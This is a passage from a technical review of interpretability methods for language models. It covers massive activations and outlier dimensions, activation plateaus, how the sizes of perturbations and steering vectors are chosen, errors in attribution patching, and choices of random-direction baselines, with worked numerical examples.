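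In LLaMA2-7B, setting four activations to zero ruins the model's performance, but setting the same four to their mean values has almost no effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that these massive activations act as fixed biases that the model depends on but that carry almost no information about the input.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the first is harder to judge because the two interventions differ greatly in size. Zeroing both values at the first token of LLaMA2-7B moves the activation by about 2,970, nearly its entire length. Setting them to their means typically moves it by about 160, because their standard deviations are only 141 and 83. As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of values near the median. This had no effect, but it moves the activation by less than 1.

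Zeroing the massive values also rescales the rest of the vector. If the other 4,094 coordinates are roughly Gaussian with a median magnitude of 0.2, their combined norm is about 20. Zeroing therefore cuts the vector's norm from 2,970 to about 20, and after normalization the remaining coordinates reach the next layer about 150 times larger than usual. The collapse could come from the missing bias, from this rescaling, or from both.

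Owen and colleagues' results also show that many models hardly depend on the extreme values. They found no clear property that separates the fragile models from the robust ones, only a weak pattern. The damage tends to be worst in models where the values jump up in the first layers, stay flat, and drop sharply at the end.

### Where the extreme values come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers, mainly their MLPs, add the extreme values to the stream. Later layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so the values persist until one or a few layers near the end add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. These values are easier to cancel than most because they are almost constant, so a late layer can store the amount needed in its weights.

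In Llama 2 7B, the early MLP's output in each affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction of length one and $\lambda_k$ is exceptionally large. The output grows with the square of the input's component along $s$, so only tokens close to that direction produce extreme values. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions. The first token reaches $s$ reliably because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Over 98 per cent of the vocabulary triggers massive activations when placed first. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrow the trigger further in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*: in each model they studied, the value of one fixed input coordinate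 to that MLP decides whether the spike occurs.

Massive activations usually accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention despite carrying little information. Normalization turns any token with massive activations into nearly the same sparse vector, which gives attention heads a fixed target. Consistent with this, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer as the sink in Llama.

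But sinks can form without large outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and changed one design choice at a time. In the ordinary pre-norm model, the largest activation was 3,818. Normalizing each layer's output as well as its input reduced the largest activation to 520, and replacing the normalizer with DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each coordinate separately, reduced it to 153. Both modified models still had sinks, and their perplexity was no worse. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also found a strong first-token sink without large outliers.

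*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes instead that massive activations serve to weaken the large gradients that sinks cause during training. A modification that reduced those gradients suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place. The role of weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, is less clear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes the growth of massive activations to it, but when Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned weight decay off, the largest value more than tripled, to 12,275.

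Qiu and colleagues argue that outlier dimensions and massive activations are both useful because they raise the normalizer's denominator, which lets the model shrink all other coordinates at once. In their 2-billion-parameter models, capping activations at 1,000 during training raised the loss by 0.006, and training diverged with a cap of 100. Using DynamicTanh, which has no shared denominator, raised the loss by 0.259. That conflicts with the 7-billion-parameter result, where DynamicTanh didn't hurt performance. Differences in learning rate may explain part of the conflict, since Qiu and colleagues could train their DynamicTanh model only at the lowest rate they tried. The two groups agree that when a model has a learned gate that can scale information down directly, the extreme values shrink and performance holds up or improves. So models may need some way to rescale, but it doesn't have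 to involve enormous activations.

### Which current models lack them

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open checkpoints from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. By the 2024 definition, 20 of them have massive activations. The largest value was 696,320, in Gemma-3-27B. The reported peaks and medians for two of the 20, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, give peak-to-median ratios of only 59 and 742, so 20 may be a slight overcount.

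Three of the four Qwen3.5 models lack massive activations, with peaks between 122 and 956. Qwen2.5-1.5B also fails the test, but only because its median is high. Its peak of 7,968 is still 574 times the median, enough to distort a norm. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B. In two pairs of models with similar total size, the mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than the ordinary models.

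Reports conflict on whether OpenAI's gpt-oss has massive activations. Its attention heads have a built-in learned sink, which should make massive activations unnecessary, and Qiu and colleagues report that they have disappeared. But Chen and colleagues measured an activation of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b, at a token whose median activation was 5.94. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests why massive activations might remain. The built-in sink absorbs attention but can't add a bias to the output, so the model may still use the first token for that. Qiu and colleagues displayed activations averaged over all layers, which could hide a spike that occurs in only some of them. Chen and colleagues' direct measurement therefore seems more reliable for the 20b model.

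A model without massive activations can still have outlier dimensions. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the activations of Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, never exceed 38.5, yet coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than all others across tokens.

### What "10 per cent of the norm" can mean

Consider an activation with 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 1,000. Its norm is

$$\sqrt{4095\times 1^2 + 1000^2} \approx 1002,$$

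but the 4,095 ordinary coordinates together have a length of only $\sqrt{4095}\approx 64$. An experimenter who adds random noise with a length of "10 per cent of the norm" adds a vector of length 100, about 1.6 times as long as all the ordinary content. Each ordinary coordinate of size 1 receives noise of about 1.6. The whole vector turns by only 5.7 degrees, so the perturbation looks mild, but the ordinary part turns by 57 degrees.

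Sizing the noise to the ordinary coordinates leads to the opposite error, because the noise barely changes the outlier. Noise of 0.1 per coordinate has a length of 6.4, a sensible 10 per cent of the length of the ordinary content, but it only changes the outlier from 1,000 to about 1,000.1. If the output stays the same, we can't tell from this experiment whether the model depends on the outlier.

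| Noise sized to | Length | Relative to the norm | Relative to the ordinary content | Typical change in the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the full norm | 100 | 10% | 157% | 0.16% |
| the ordinary coordinates | 6.4 | 0.6% | 10% | 0.01% |

Both conclusions depend on the normalizer's gain for the outlier coordinate, which scales the outlier before it reaches the next layer. Qiu and colleagues found that gains on outlier dimensions are often tiny, for instance 0.006 where the average is 1. The next table shows the same activation passed through RMSNorm with a gain of either 0.006 or 1 on the outlier and 1 on every other coordinate.

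| Gain on the outlier | Outlier in the layer's input | Length of ordinary content in the layer's input | Turn caused by noise of length 100 | Turn caused by noise of length 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.9 | 4.1 | 5.7° | 0.4° |
| 0.006 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 57° | 5.7° |

With the small gain, the layer's input consists almost entirely of ordinary content. The noise of length 100 is then as disruptive as the comparison with the ordinary content suggests, and the noise of length 6.4 is a 10 per cent perturbation of the layer's input. Leaving the outlier untouched matters less, because very little of it reaches the layer directly.

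But the outlier still sets the scale. Doubling it to 2,000 moves the activation by a distance equal to its own norm. With a gain of 0.006, this turns the layer's input by only about 5 degrees but halves its length. Noise sized to the ordinary coordinates does not test this effect.

If the gain is 1, the relative size of 10 per cent correctly describes the change in the layer's input. Even then, the weight matrix that follows may have near-zero entries for the outlier, which has the same effect as a small gain. Gains also differ between layers, so the same perturbation can be mild for one layer and severe for another. At tokens with massive activations, the extreme coordinates probably keep a substantial gain wherever attention uses them as a fixed target, since a gain of 0.006 would make them too small to stand out.

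### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy, as in layer sweeps, is to use the median norm over tokens. Suppose a ten-token prompt has one token with a norm of 2,970, as in LLaMA2-7B, and nine with a norm of 20. The mean norm is 315 and the median is 20, so a perturbation sized at 10 per cent of the mean has a norm of 31.5, which is larger than that of an ordinary activation. But the median only helps if the extreme tokens are rare. An outlier dimension inflates every token's norm, and so raises the median too. A single median also hides real differences between ordinary tokens.

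Experimenters can also treat the first token separately. A steering vector of length 20 added at every position, at right angles to the activations, would turn the ordinary tokens in that prompt by 45 degrees and the first by 0.4 degrees, so an average of the two angles would describe neither. Leaving the first token out of a patch often makes no difference, because if both prompts begin with the same start token, it can't attend to anything later and its activations are identical in both runs. But leaving it out of a noise or steering experiment means not testing the token that many heads attend to most.

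Position alone doesn't reliably identify extreme tokens, either. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop unless the prompt begins with the special start token. Owen and colleagues found that without that token, Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models have no massive activations but also predict text less well. It is safer to include the start token if the model was trained with one and to flag extreme tokens by their activation values.

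Per-coordinate standardization deals with outlier dimensions. It replaces each coordinate by its distance from the mean in standard deviations, $z_i = (x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$, with $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ computed over a dataset. The means cancel in a displacement, so its standardized length is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardization by comparing cosines between words with human similarity ratings from four datasets; they did not test it on perturbations. Standardization improved the match in nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT, and did best overall. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance. Late layers that had seemed to represent word meaning poorly turned out to represent it about as well as the middle layers.

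Standardization has several drawbacks for sizing perturbations. Massive activations can inflate the standard deviations. If one token in a thousand has a value of 2,557 in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is about 81, although on ordinary tokens it may be 0.3. The standardized length then understates a change in that coordinate about 270-fold, so $\sigma_i$ has to be computed without the extreme tokens. Standardization also gives full weight to coordinates that barely affect the next layer. Because it treats coordinates as independent, it misses a dominant direction spread over many of them, which a covariance-weighted distance would capture.

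The most transparent option is to report sizes with and without the outliers. In the worked example, the noise of length 100 has a relative size of 10 per cent with the outlier and 157 per cent without it, and a reader who sees both won't mistake it for a small perturbation. This requires choosing how many coordinates to leave out. In GPT-2's final layer, cosine similarities computed from the remaining coordinates explained 82 per cent of the variance in the original similarities after Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate, but only 23 per cent after they removed three. A report therefore has to list the excluded coordinates and the rule that selected them.

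The exclusion should also apply only to the measurement. Deleting the outlier from the activation while the model runs is itself an intervention, and in the example it would make every other coordinate about 16 times larger in the next layer's input.

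## Activation plateaus: small perturbations change little until a threshold

Small displacements from the activations a model produces on real text often have almost no effect on later layers. Past some threshold, a little more displacement changes the output sharply. Researchers call the region below the threshold an activation plateau. Because the response is not proportional to the size of the displacement, even an accurate relative size doesn't predict how much the output will change.

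### Real and random starting points in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They changed the residual stream only at the last position, just before block 1. Blocks are numbered from zero, so eleven of the model's twelve blocks came after the change.

Half of the starting points were real activations. The others were random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so their lengths were realistic. From each starting point, Heimersheim and Mendel moved towards other random vectors from the same distribution. They rotated the activation through 180 degrees at constant length and recorded the KL divergence from the unperturbed output along the way. They also tried straight-line displacements up to the length of the base activation.

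The KL divergence barely moved until perturbations to real activations reached about 40 degrees, but it rose immediately when the starting activations were random. The perturbation directions were random in both cases, so the difference must come from the starting point. Heimersheim and Mendel concede that this may only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on vectors it never produces.

A flat start in KL divergence is weak evidence of a plateau on its own. The divergence has its minimum, zero, where the two distributions are identical, so for small changes $\Delta z$ in the logits

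$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\Delta z),$$

where the variance is over tokens drawn from the original output distribution $P$. If the logits changed in exact proportion to the displacement, a tenth of the displacement would give only a hundredth of the divergence. The problem also shows up in practice. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, got a step-shaped KL curve even when they perturbed the activation right before the unembedding, where no layers remain that could produce a plateau.

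But the metric can't explain everything, since random starting points showed no flat region under the same metric. In a comment on the experiment, Heimersheim says that the difference between real and random starting points disappeared when they perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, so the difference seems to depend on the layers in between.

Giglemiani and colleagues preferred to measure the L2 distance after the last block. This distance rises gently in a straight line at first, then steeply. They moved 1,000 real activations, typically about 56 long, in steps of length 0.5. For random directions, the curve left its initial straight line at a displacement of 15 on average (27 per cent of the typical length) and was steepest at 26 (47 per cent). The KL divergence rose most steeply at 29.

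A 40-degree rotation of an activation of length 56 is a displacement of 38, so the two experiments give different end points for the plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated the activation instead of moving it in a straight line. They took the 40-degree figure from example curves, so it is best treated as a rough value for one model and one set-up. Vardhan and Teja saw damage from much smaller rotations, but they rotated every token position in several layers at once.

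### Stable regions between prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. They ran two prompts and stored their last-position activations after the first layer, $A$ and $B$. Then they ran the first prompt again with $A$ replaced by a mixture of the two, for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured

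$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert_2,$$

where $F$ gives the last-position activation after the final layer. Dividing by $d(1)$ makes every curve run from 0 to 1. A proportional response is then a straight line with a slope of 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply between them, so most mixtures gave nearly the same result as one prompt or the other. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. The model is not linear inside these regions. Between dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in its last layer changed sign, although the output usually jumped only once.

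Some prompt pairs show no plateau. The curve was close to a straight line between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". Janiak and colleagues infer that both activations lie in the same region. Because the curve is divided by $d(1)$, it can be straight even when the total change is small. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

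The link between regions and meaning is less certain than the examples suggest. The evidence ties regions more firmly to token identity, and perhaps to the distance between activations. Among many prompt pairs tested in Qwen2-0.5B, those with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently shared a last token, while those with a maximum slope above 10 had different last tokens. But prompts that share a last token, such as "003:006 And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", needn't be similar in meaning. After a single layer, the last-position activation probably still reflects mostly the last token, so the activations in these pairs may simply start close together.

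With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, randomly initialized OLMo models gave nearly straight lines, and the jump sharpened during training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. In both the OLMo and Qwen2 families, larger trained models had sharper median curves. A sharper median could mean that more pairs have a jump or that each jump is steeper.

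The jump was smoother but still present when Janiak and colleagues intervened after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models when they rotated activations at an early layer.

### Activations assembled from SAE directions

If an activation is just a sum of features, a suitable sum of SAE directions should have a plateau around it too. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this at the same place in GPT-2 small. A real activation there used about 21 SAE directions on average, and the strongest accounted for about half of the total. They kept these strengths and replaced the directions in one of three ways:

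- They chose new directions at random.
- They replaced each direction with one that is active about equally often ("frequency-matched").
- They also reproduced the cosine similarities between the strongest direction and the others ("structured").

They first used the results as targets, pushing real activations towards them and recording where the L2 curve was steepest. The table gives the average position of that point, first as a length and then as a share of the distance to the target.

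| Target | Displacement at steepest rise | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Structured | 21.7 | 56% |
| Frequency-matched | 24.9 | 57% |
| Randomly chosen SAE directions | 25.7 | 55% |
| Covariance-matched random vector | 26.2 | 65% |

When perturbations are measured by length, the structured targets look almost like real activations, and the randomly chosen SAE directions look almost like random vectors. When perturbations are measured as a share of the distance to the target, all three SAE constructions are about the same. Giglemiani and colleagues explain part of this change by noting that frequency-matched targets lie farther from the starting point than structured ones. They still write that both outperform randomly chosen directions on the relative scale, but their figures don't support that. The structured recipe's apparent benefit in this test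 seems to be largely an effect of distance.

In the plateau test, Giglemiani and colleagues started from real, synthetic or random activations, pushed each towards a random vector, and recorded when the L2 distance at the end of the model passed 20. Real activations could be pushed furthest before crossing this threshold. Structured synthetic activations did about as well as random ones, and frequency-matched synthetic activations crossed earliest. However, SAE reconstructions of real activations did have a plateau. SAE directions can therefore combine into an activation with a plateau, but the synthetic activations lack something about how real activations combine these directions. A single cutoff of 20 can't distinguish a short plateau from a steeper initial slope, and the test covers one layer of one small model.

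### Choosing a size when there is a threshold

A null result at one small perturbation size is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction. Adding an orthogonal vector a tenth as long as the activation turns the activation by less than 6 degrees, which is far inside the plateau in Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment. If the output doesn't change, the experimenter has learned only that the threshold in that direction is above 10 per cent of the activation's norm.

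Testing only one large perturbation size can hide differences between directions. If the output starts to respond at 15 degrees in one direction and at 40 in another, a 90-degree perturbation has a large effect in both, and the difference may be invisible. Full activation patches often skip past the threshold too. Two activations in GPT-2 small are typically 40 to 50 apart, which is an angle of about 42 to 53 degrees for vectors of length 56. Patching in mixtures of the two activations, as Janiak and colleagues do, shows where between them the output changes.

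Averaging over inputs can hide the threshold even when the experimenter tests many sizes. If each prompt's output jumps all at once, but the thresholds are spread evenly between relative sizes of 0.2 and 0.8, the average change rises in a straight line over that range. A median would keep the jump but hide how much the thresholds vary. They vary considerably in Giglemiani and colleagues' data. For perturbations towards real activations, the steepest point came at a displacement of 20.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.

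### Why slope-based estimates can miss the effect

Patching every component separately is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, introduced this as a linear approximation to activation patching. For an outcome measure $M$ and a displacement $\delta$, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(x)\cdot\delta.$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for all components at once, but only at the base activation. If the base activation is on a plateau and $\delta$ reaches past the edge, the estimate applies the plateau's small slope to all of $\delta$ and comes out too small. If $M$ is the KL divergence from the base run, its gradient at the base activation is exactly zero, so every estimate is zero too.

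Attention weights, which a softmax computes from attention scores, hardly respond to small changes in score when they are close to 0 or 1. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching misses important components for this reason. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $w$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/w)$. For a weight of 0.001, this is a rise of 6.9, which lifts the weight to about 0.5. A linear estimate from the initial slope gives an increase of only 0.007, about 70 times too small. To address this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and use the linear approximation only for the computation after it.

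Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at the base activation, and $\Phi$ contains the higher-order terms. If we double the displacement, the estimate doubles but the leading error term quadruples. Slopes are therefore least reliable for long displacements, which are also the ones most likely to leave a plateau.

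In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of attention head L4H11 by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 27th by this estimate but 7th by exact patching. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to nonlinearity in later layers rather than at the patched component, but they didn't test whether a plateau caused the underestimate.

Adding the second-order term usually helps, as does recomputing the slope and curvature at several points along the path. The table gives the error on the five most important components as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must identify which of two people receives something.

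| Model and task | Slope only | Second-order term added | Five steps along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

For Pythia-410M, the displacement was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. The Gemma result is harder to explain. Five second-order steps and ten steps of integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path, both left errors of almost 41 per cent, even though following the slope along the whole path should converge on the exact effect. The close agreement between the two methods, despite their large errors, suggests some problem besides too few steps.

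Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of all flagged estimates were that far off. The score uses derivatives at the base activation, so it could not flag bad estimates on a perfectly flat plateau.

Slopes can also overstate an effect if the base activation is on a steep part of a curve that soon levels off. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found such a curve for one connection between components. Across all connections, the exact effects were about half the size of the estimates and only weakly correlated with them ($R^2 = 0.27$).

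A practical compromise is to patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that each component's error tended to recur across prompts. On a fact-completion task, corrections learned from a few prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent.

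### What a dose-response curve should report

A dose-response curve plots the effect of an intervention against its size. The numbers below are invented. They describe adding a vector at one layer, at the last position of each of 50 prompts, where the activations have length 60. The vector is at right angles to the activations, and the control is a random vector of the same length as the added one.

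| Relative size | Length | Angle | Median KL | Middle half of prompts | Prompts with KL above 0.5 | Median KL, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 2.9° | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5.7° | 0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11.3° | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 6% | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 16.7° | 0.12 | 0.04–0.55 | 26% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 21.8° | 0.70 | 0.15–1.40 | 58% | 0.04 |
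| 0.6 | 36 | 31.0° | 1.90 | 1.20–2.30 | 90% | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 38.7° | 2.40 | 2.00–2.80 | 98% | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 45.0° | 2.60 | 2.20–3.00 | 100% | 1.80 |

An experimenter who tested only a relative size of 0.1 would report no effect. At 0.4, the vector looks highly specific because its median KL is about 17 times the control's. At 1.0, the ratio is only 1.4, and the vector looks little better than noise. Across the full curve, the median KL passes 0.5 at a relative size of about 0.37 for the vector and 0.68 for the control. The threshold also differs between prompts, since at 0.4 some outputs have changed a great deal and others very little, as shown in the column for the middle half of prompts.

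The perturbation sizes should run from one that clearly has no effect to the point where the effect levels off, with closer spacing around the jump. KL divergence exaggerates the flat start, so a second curve showing L2 distance at a late layer is useful. Experimenters should also report the layer, the token positions and how they moved the activation, because a threshold found by rotating the activation at one position may not hold for a vector added at all of them.

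Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarize each response curve by its plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the median response over 30 prompts passes a cutoff. They first tried one cutoff for all directions, but responses differed up to about 70-fold between directions, so some curves never reached it and others passed it almost at once. They then compared directions in pairs and set the cutoff at half the maximum response of the weaker one. Halving or doubling this cutoff didn't change their conclusions. Setting the cutoff relative to the weaker direction gives every direction an angle, even one whose effect is tiny at every size, so the maximum response should be reported with the angle.

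Some prompts may never cross a fixed cutoff. Dropping them would make the typical threshold look lower than it is, so the report should count them as having a threshold above the largest perturbation size tested.

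## Random directions and directions taken from real activations

How far an activation can move before the output changes depends on the direction. To claim that a model is especially sensitive to one direction, researchers need other directions to compare it with, and they usually draw these at random. They can do this in several ways, and some findings shrank or disappeared when researchers switched methods.

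### Moving towards another text's activation

In their second experiment on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel started from a real activation and varied only the direction in which they pushed it. They pushed it either towards the activation of an unrelated text or towards a random vector drawn from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The output changed sooner when they pushed towards the other text's activation, whether they moved in a straight line or rotated the activation at constant norm.

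Their explanation is that two real activations should differ in a few hundred features, so moving from one to the other concentrates the change in those features. A random displacement of the same length spreads over many thousands of features and may change each one too little for the model to react.

However, the two groups of directions overlapped. Heimersheim and Mendel recorded the perturbation size at which the KL divergence passed 0.5, and these sizes separated the groups less cleanly than the example curves had suggested. Giglemiani and colleagues also found that the response was steepest at shorter lengths for perturbations towards real activations than for those towards random ones. But at any given length, the shares of the two groups that had passed their steepest point differed by at most 45 percentage points.

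Heimersheim and Mendel also tried isotropic random directions, which are drawn uniformly from all directions in the space. These affected the output so much less than the other two kinds that Heimersheim and Mendel rejected them as a baseline.

### Five ways to choose a direction

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel had computed both kinds of direction by subtracting the base activation $x$ from a target $y$. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way to the target gives

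$$x + t(y-x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,y,$$

so the intervention removes the original content while it adds new content. Adding an SAE direction or an isotropic random vector doesn't remove the original content in this way. Lee and Heimersheim therefore compared five kinds of direction. In the table, $g$ is a draw from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, $r$ is a covariance-matched random vector, and $a$ is an activation from another text.

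| Direction | Formula, before scaling to length one | Subtracts the base activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | $g$ | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | $r - x$ | yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $r_1 - r_2$ | no |
| Real difference | $a - x$ | yes |
| Real mixture | $a_1 - a_2$ | no |

A "mixture" is also a difference between two vectors, but neither of them is the base activation. The name comes from the idea that activations are sums of features. If $f_i(a)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in activation $a$ and $d_i$ is its direction, then

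$$a_1 - a_2 \approx \sum_i \bigl[f_i(a_1) - f_i(a_2)\bigr]\,d_i,$$

which is a weighted mixture of feature directions. Some weights are negative, and a negative amount of a feature may not mean anything to the model.

Lee and Heimersheim added these directions to the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 6, at every position of 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They tried lengths from 0 to 101 and averaged the KL divergence over about 2 million tokens. The longest displacements exceeded the average distance between two real activations at this layer, which is 81.59.

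Differences changed the output more than mixtures of the same length, whether the vectors were real or random. Covariance-matched mixtures had a much larger effect than isotropic directions. As in the original experiment, real differences had a larger effect than covariance-matched differences. But real mixtures had only a slightly larger effect than covariance-matched mixtures, so the advantage of real activations nearly disappeared when the base activation was not subtracted.

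In the longer forum version, they report the same order of differences and mixtures at layer 2, but the gap there was minimal when they measured L2 distance at the last layer instead of KL divergence. In September 2024, Heimersheim, who took part in both studies, added a note to the original post saying that he was less confident in the sensitive-directions result and that these baseline effects may largely explain it.

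### Why the gap nearly vanishes for mixtures

Subtracting the base activation can't be the whole explanation, because both kinds of difference do it and real differences still had the larger effect. Some algebra helps to narrow down the cause. Write the base activation as $x = m + u$, where $m$ is the average activation and $u$ is the part specific to this text. For a small displacement $\delta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is around $x$. Averaging over random displacements gives

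$$\text{mixtures: } \operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma), \qquad \text{differences: } \tfrac12\bigl(u^{\mathsf T}Fu + \operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)\bigr),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of real activations and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Both expressions depend only on the mean and covariance, which the random vectors share with the real ones. For small displacements, real and covariance-matched vectors should therefore have about the same average effect in any model. The average effects are only approximately equal here because Lee and Heimersheim scaled every direction to the same length.

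A gap between real and covariance-matched vectors must thus come mainly from larger displacements. Real differences have an advantage there because a long enough displacement ends exactly at another text's activation, and the model then predicts how that text continues. A covariance-matched difference ends at a vector the model would not normally produce. A real mixture does too, because $x + a_1 - a_2$ isn't the activation of any text, and this may be why real mixtures have so little advantage. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would account for all four results.

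If $F$ had nothing to do with the text, the expressions for differences and mixtures would be equal on average over many texts. If differences have a larger effect than mixtures even at small lengths, the model must be more sensitive to losing the content it is currently using than to typical variation between activations. Lee and Heimersheim also intervened at every position, so a difference weakens the text's content throughout, and later layers can't recover it from a neighbouring token.

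Part of the gap between differences and mixtures is geometric. If $x$ and $y$ have the same length, the cosine between $y-x$ and $x$ is $-\lVert y-x\rVert/(2\lVert x\rVert)$, so a difference always points partly against the base activation $x$. At the early layer that Giglemiani and colleagues studied, activations had a norm of about 56 and were about 40 apart, which gives a cosine of −0.36. A difference of length 40 therefore turns the activation by 42 degrees, while a mixture displacement of the same length at right angles to the activation turns it by 36 degrees.

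Rotating at constant norm doesn't remove the problem, because it ignores only the part of the displacement along $x$, and most of $u$ is orthogonal to $x$. With the same figures, and assuming that $u$ is orthogonal to the average activation, $u$ has a length of 28 and its component orthogonal to $x$ has a length of 24. The rotation therefore still removes much of what is specific to the text. This is consistent with Heimersheim and Mendel's finding that real targets have an advantage in both modes.

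### What a random baseline holds fixed

An isotropic random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all dimensions, on average, but later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) measured this with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final activations with respect to earlier activations, and found that a small number of directions account for most of the downstream effect. Suppose a model with 768 dimensions responds only to displacements within a 77-dimensional subspace. About 10 per cent of an isotropic vector's squared length lies in that subspace, so a vector of length 50 has an effective length of about 16.

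Isotropic directions can have visible effects if they are long enough. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of SAE features behind a model's assistant persona, used 50 isotropic directions at each of three layers as controls, each as long as a real feature's peak activation. At the three layers, 72, 60 and 40 per cent of them passed the study's screen for steering effects, but none produced the assistant-like behaviour that some features did. This is good evidence that large perturbations don't generally produce that behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a random direction with realistic covariance could.

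Covariance-matched directions put more of their length where real activations vary most, but they are drawn from a normal distribution, which can poorly match activations with rare extreme values. For example, if the first token of every 128-token text has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate and all other tokens have values near zero there, that coordinate's standard deviation is about 264. If the variation in the remaining coordinates typically has a length of 60, most covariance-matched vectors point mainly along this one coordinate. A real mixture contains the extreme value only if exactly one of its two activations comes from a first token, which happens less than 2 per cent of the time.

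Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's strictest baseline is a "random-difference" direction, which is an average of 30 real mixtures. They construct it exactly like a steering vector, except that the paired prompts share no concept. Averaging makes it similar to a covariance-matched direction, because the sum of many independent differences approaches a normal distribution. It therefore controls for the covariance and the averaging procedure, but keeps little of the finer structure of any single pair.

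*SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, compares them with three kinds of random direction. The first is isotropic. The second is a random direction within the eight principal components, the orthogonal directions along which activations vary most. The third starts from the paired differences $d_i$ whose average is the steering vector, and flips their signs at random:

$$v = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability.}$$

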